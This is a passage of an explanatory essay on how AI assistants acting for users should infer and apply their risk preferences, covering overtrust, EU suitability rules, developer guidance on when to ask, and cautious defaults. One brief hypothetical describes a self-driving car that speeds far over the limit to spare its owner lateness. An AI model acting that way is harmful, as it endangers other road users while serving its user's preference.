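Some participants instead moved towards the agent's view. One objected to automatic control of appliances, read the agent's answer, and decided that the real problem was control by a third party. The agent may have helped the participant clarify their view or talked them into a new one. Fell concludes that taking part can be an "overtrust engine", because people see how the agent was tailored to them and watch it improve on the examples they discuss.

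The study is small and has no comparison group of people who received an agent without helping to design it, so it can't show that helping with the design caused the trust. People also give different answers to the same unfamiliar question on different days, which would produce some mismatches even with a perfect agent. But people gave their ratings without seeing how their agents did on the new scenarios, and almost anyone who approves a profile is in the same position.

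If an assistant describes our user as "moderately cautious about everyday purchases", the user will probably agree. Their agreement doesn't narrow the range, because the description fits someone who would pay $40 for the warranty as well as someone who would pay $110. A builder can learn more by having the user make a few new choices before seeing the assistant's picks, then counting the matches. If the builder corrects the profile afterwards, the next check needs different choices.

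### What advisers and AI developers already do

Human financial advisers also have to decide when they know enough to recommend something. In the European Union, the main investment law, MiFID II, requires them to carry out a suitability assessment. Citi's *Global Trustee and Fiduciary Services Bite-Sized* (2026) describes the assessment's purpose as matching recommendations to the client's financial situation, needs and objectives.

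The law requires the adviser to ask separately about the client's tolerance for risk and their ability to bear losses. This distinguishes a cautious user from one who couldn't pay a $1,000 repair bill. The adviser must also find out what the client knows about the type of investment. An adviser who can't get the necessary information must not make a recommendation.

The EU has agreed to relax part of this test. Citi explains that advisers who recommend only diversified, simple and cost-efficient products will no longer have to assess the client's investment knowledge. Suitability assessments will also have to be based on proportionate and necessary information, according to FinTech Global's *EU deal tightens retail investment rules to protect consumers*.

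These changes are not yet in effect. Matheson's *The Retail Investment Strategy* (2026) reports that the Council endorsed the final text in June 2026 and that the European Parliament still had to confirm it. The law firm Linklaters expects publication no earlier than the last quarter of 2026, with most of the changes applying 30 months later, around the second quarter of 2029. Until then, advisers must do the fuller assessment.

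The planned reform follows similar reasoning to the act-or-ask rule. If a product is reasonably safe for almost any client, the adviser needs to know less about the particular client. The requirement for proportionate information is also a good standard for an assistant. For example, an assistant doesn't need ten years of a user's email to choose a warranty.

AI developers leave more room for guessing. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic tells Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and to ask when the request is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, where waiting for an answer can take a lot of time, Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices clear and reversible. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to weigh the harm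 of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking, and to ask more readily when mistakes would be serious.

This flexibility suits an assistant that handles hundreds of small requests, most of which don't justify a questionnaire. Its weakness is that it depends on the model detecting the ambiguity. A model that has already stored "prefers moderate cover" may treat a $60 warranty as a clear case and buy it. Calculating the best choice at both ends of the range reveals the uncertainty, regardless of what the model has stored about the user.

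### Which mistake is worse

Sometimes the user doesn't answer, and the assistant has to risk a mistake. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this to choosing between two tuberculosis tests. The first wrongly diagnoses 1% of healthy people and misses 10% of sick ones, while the second wrongly diagnoses 10% of healthy people and misses 1% of sick ones. If leaving a sick person untreated is worse than treating a healthy one, the second test is better.

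Lara Buchak argues that when we take risks for other people without knowing their risk preferences, we should assume that they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. Her example is a driver who discovers that the back seat belts in a carpool don't work. The driver would need the passengers' permission to set off without fixing them, but could fix them and arrive late without asking, even if everyone would have preferred to take the risk.

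If we take the top of the user's range as the limit of reasonable caution, then under Buchak's principle the assistant should buy the warranty at any price up to $117. A user at the bottom of the range, who values it at $37, could then overpay by up to $80.

Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the principle counts the harm of a loss but not of a missed gain. A client whose adviser invests too cautiously loses a chance of a richer retirement and has grounds for complaint. Giving losses much more weight than missed gains already assumes a strong kind of risk aversion, so a developer who builds in a cautious default may be imposing their own risk preference on users.

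The carpool example is persuasive partly because the possible harm is severe and the precaution takes only some time. For a $600 laptop repair, the assistant can instead compare the largest possible mistake on each side. The warranty could be worth anywhere from $37 to $117 to the user, so buying it for $60 could cost them up to $23 more than it is worth to them, while declining it could cost them up to $57. Buying is the safer guess up to a price of about $77, the midpoint of that range, and declining is safer above it.

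Whether to ask also depends on how easily the choice can be reversed. If the shop allows cancellations for 14 days, the assistant can buy the warranty, tell the user and cancel it if they object. Skipping the warranty is harder to reverse, because the user usually can't buy one after the laptop has broken.

Caution also does more harm when an assistant applies it to many small decisions. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a coin flip that wins $1,000 or loses $750. Many people would refuse it once but accept a hundred flips, because each flip gains $125 on average and the chance of losing money overall is only about 7%. An assistant that used our user's profile would refuse a single flip at every value of r in the range. With an exponential curve, it would also refuse all hundred, because under that curve independent bets never become more attractive in bulk. A builder should therefore check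 the combined effect of the assistant's decisions over a year, as well as whether each one fits the profile.

### Copying the user or setting limits

Even with a perfect profile, a builder would have to choose between a proxy that copies its user and an off-the-shelf tool with limits set by its developer.

Whether an assistant should act as the user's proxy depends partly on why risk matters to people. Suppose an adviser puts a cautious client's retirement savings into a bet that could lose everything, and it pays slightly more than a safe investment would have. The client has lost nothing if their caution was only a strategy for having enough money, but the adviser has wronged them if they also minded the risk being taken. If people do mind this, there is more reason to use a proxy. There is also more reason to use one when the assistant speaks for the user, such as in writing emails or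 negotiating, because other people will take its behaviour as the user's own.

Clatterbuck and colleagues see more strengths in the tool. The data for copying a user's risk preferences are often poor, and some users want risks that a developer shouldn't help them take. Human professionals don't simply copy their clients' preferences either. A doctor can refuse a risky operation a patient wants, and a financial adviser doesn't have to help a client put all their savings into cryptocurrency.

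A tool can still offer some choice. Clatterbuck and colleagues point to three model portfolios from Charles Schwab, which hold 30%, 60% and 80% in shares. The accompanying table shows that their worst losses between 1970 and 2014 would have been 14.0%, 32.3% and 44.4%. An investor can see what each option involves, and none is entirely shares. But three portfolios can't fit everyone, and an investor who wants 45% in shares has to accept more or less risk than they would like.

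Acting on a user's aversion to one risk can also create another. If a self-driving car learns that its owner hates being late, it might drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit, reducing the risk of lateness but endangering the owner and everyone else on the road. A better estimate of the owner's preference wouldn't solve this, so the developer needs to limit what the car may do.

Clatterbuck and colleagues list deferring to the user within limits as one compromise, and it seems the best choice for the assistant in our example. The assistant can follow the user's range of r for warranties and deductibles, where a mistake costs the user tens of dollars and affects nobody else. For decisions that could cost thousands, where an r inferred from a $500 deductible is unreliable, the developer can require the assistant to ask the user regardless of what the profile recommends. The assistant should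 also tell the user about these limits, so that they don't mistake the developer's caution for an estimate of their own risk preferences.
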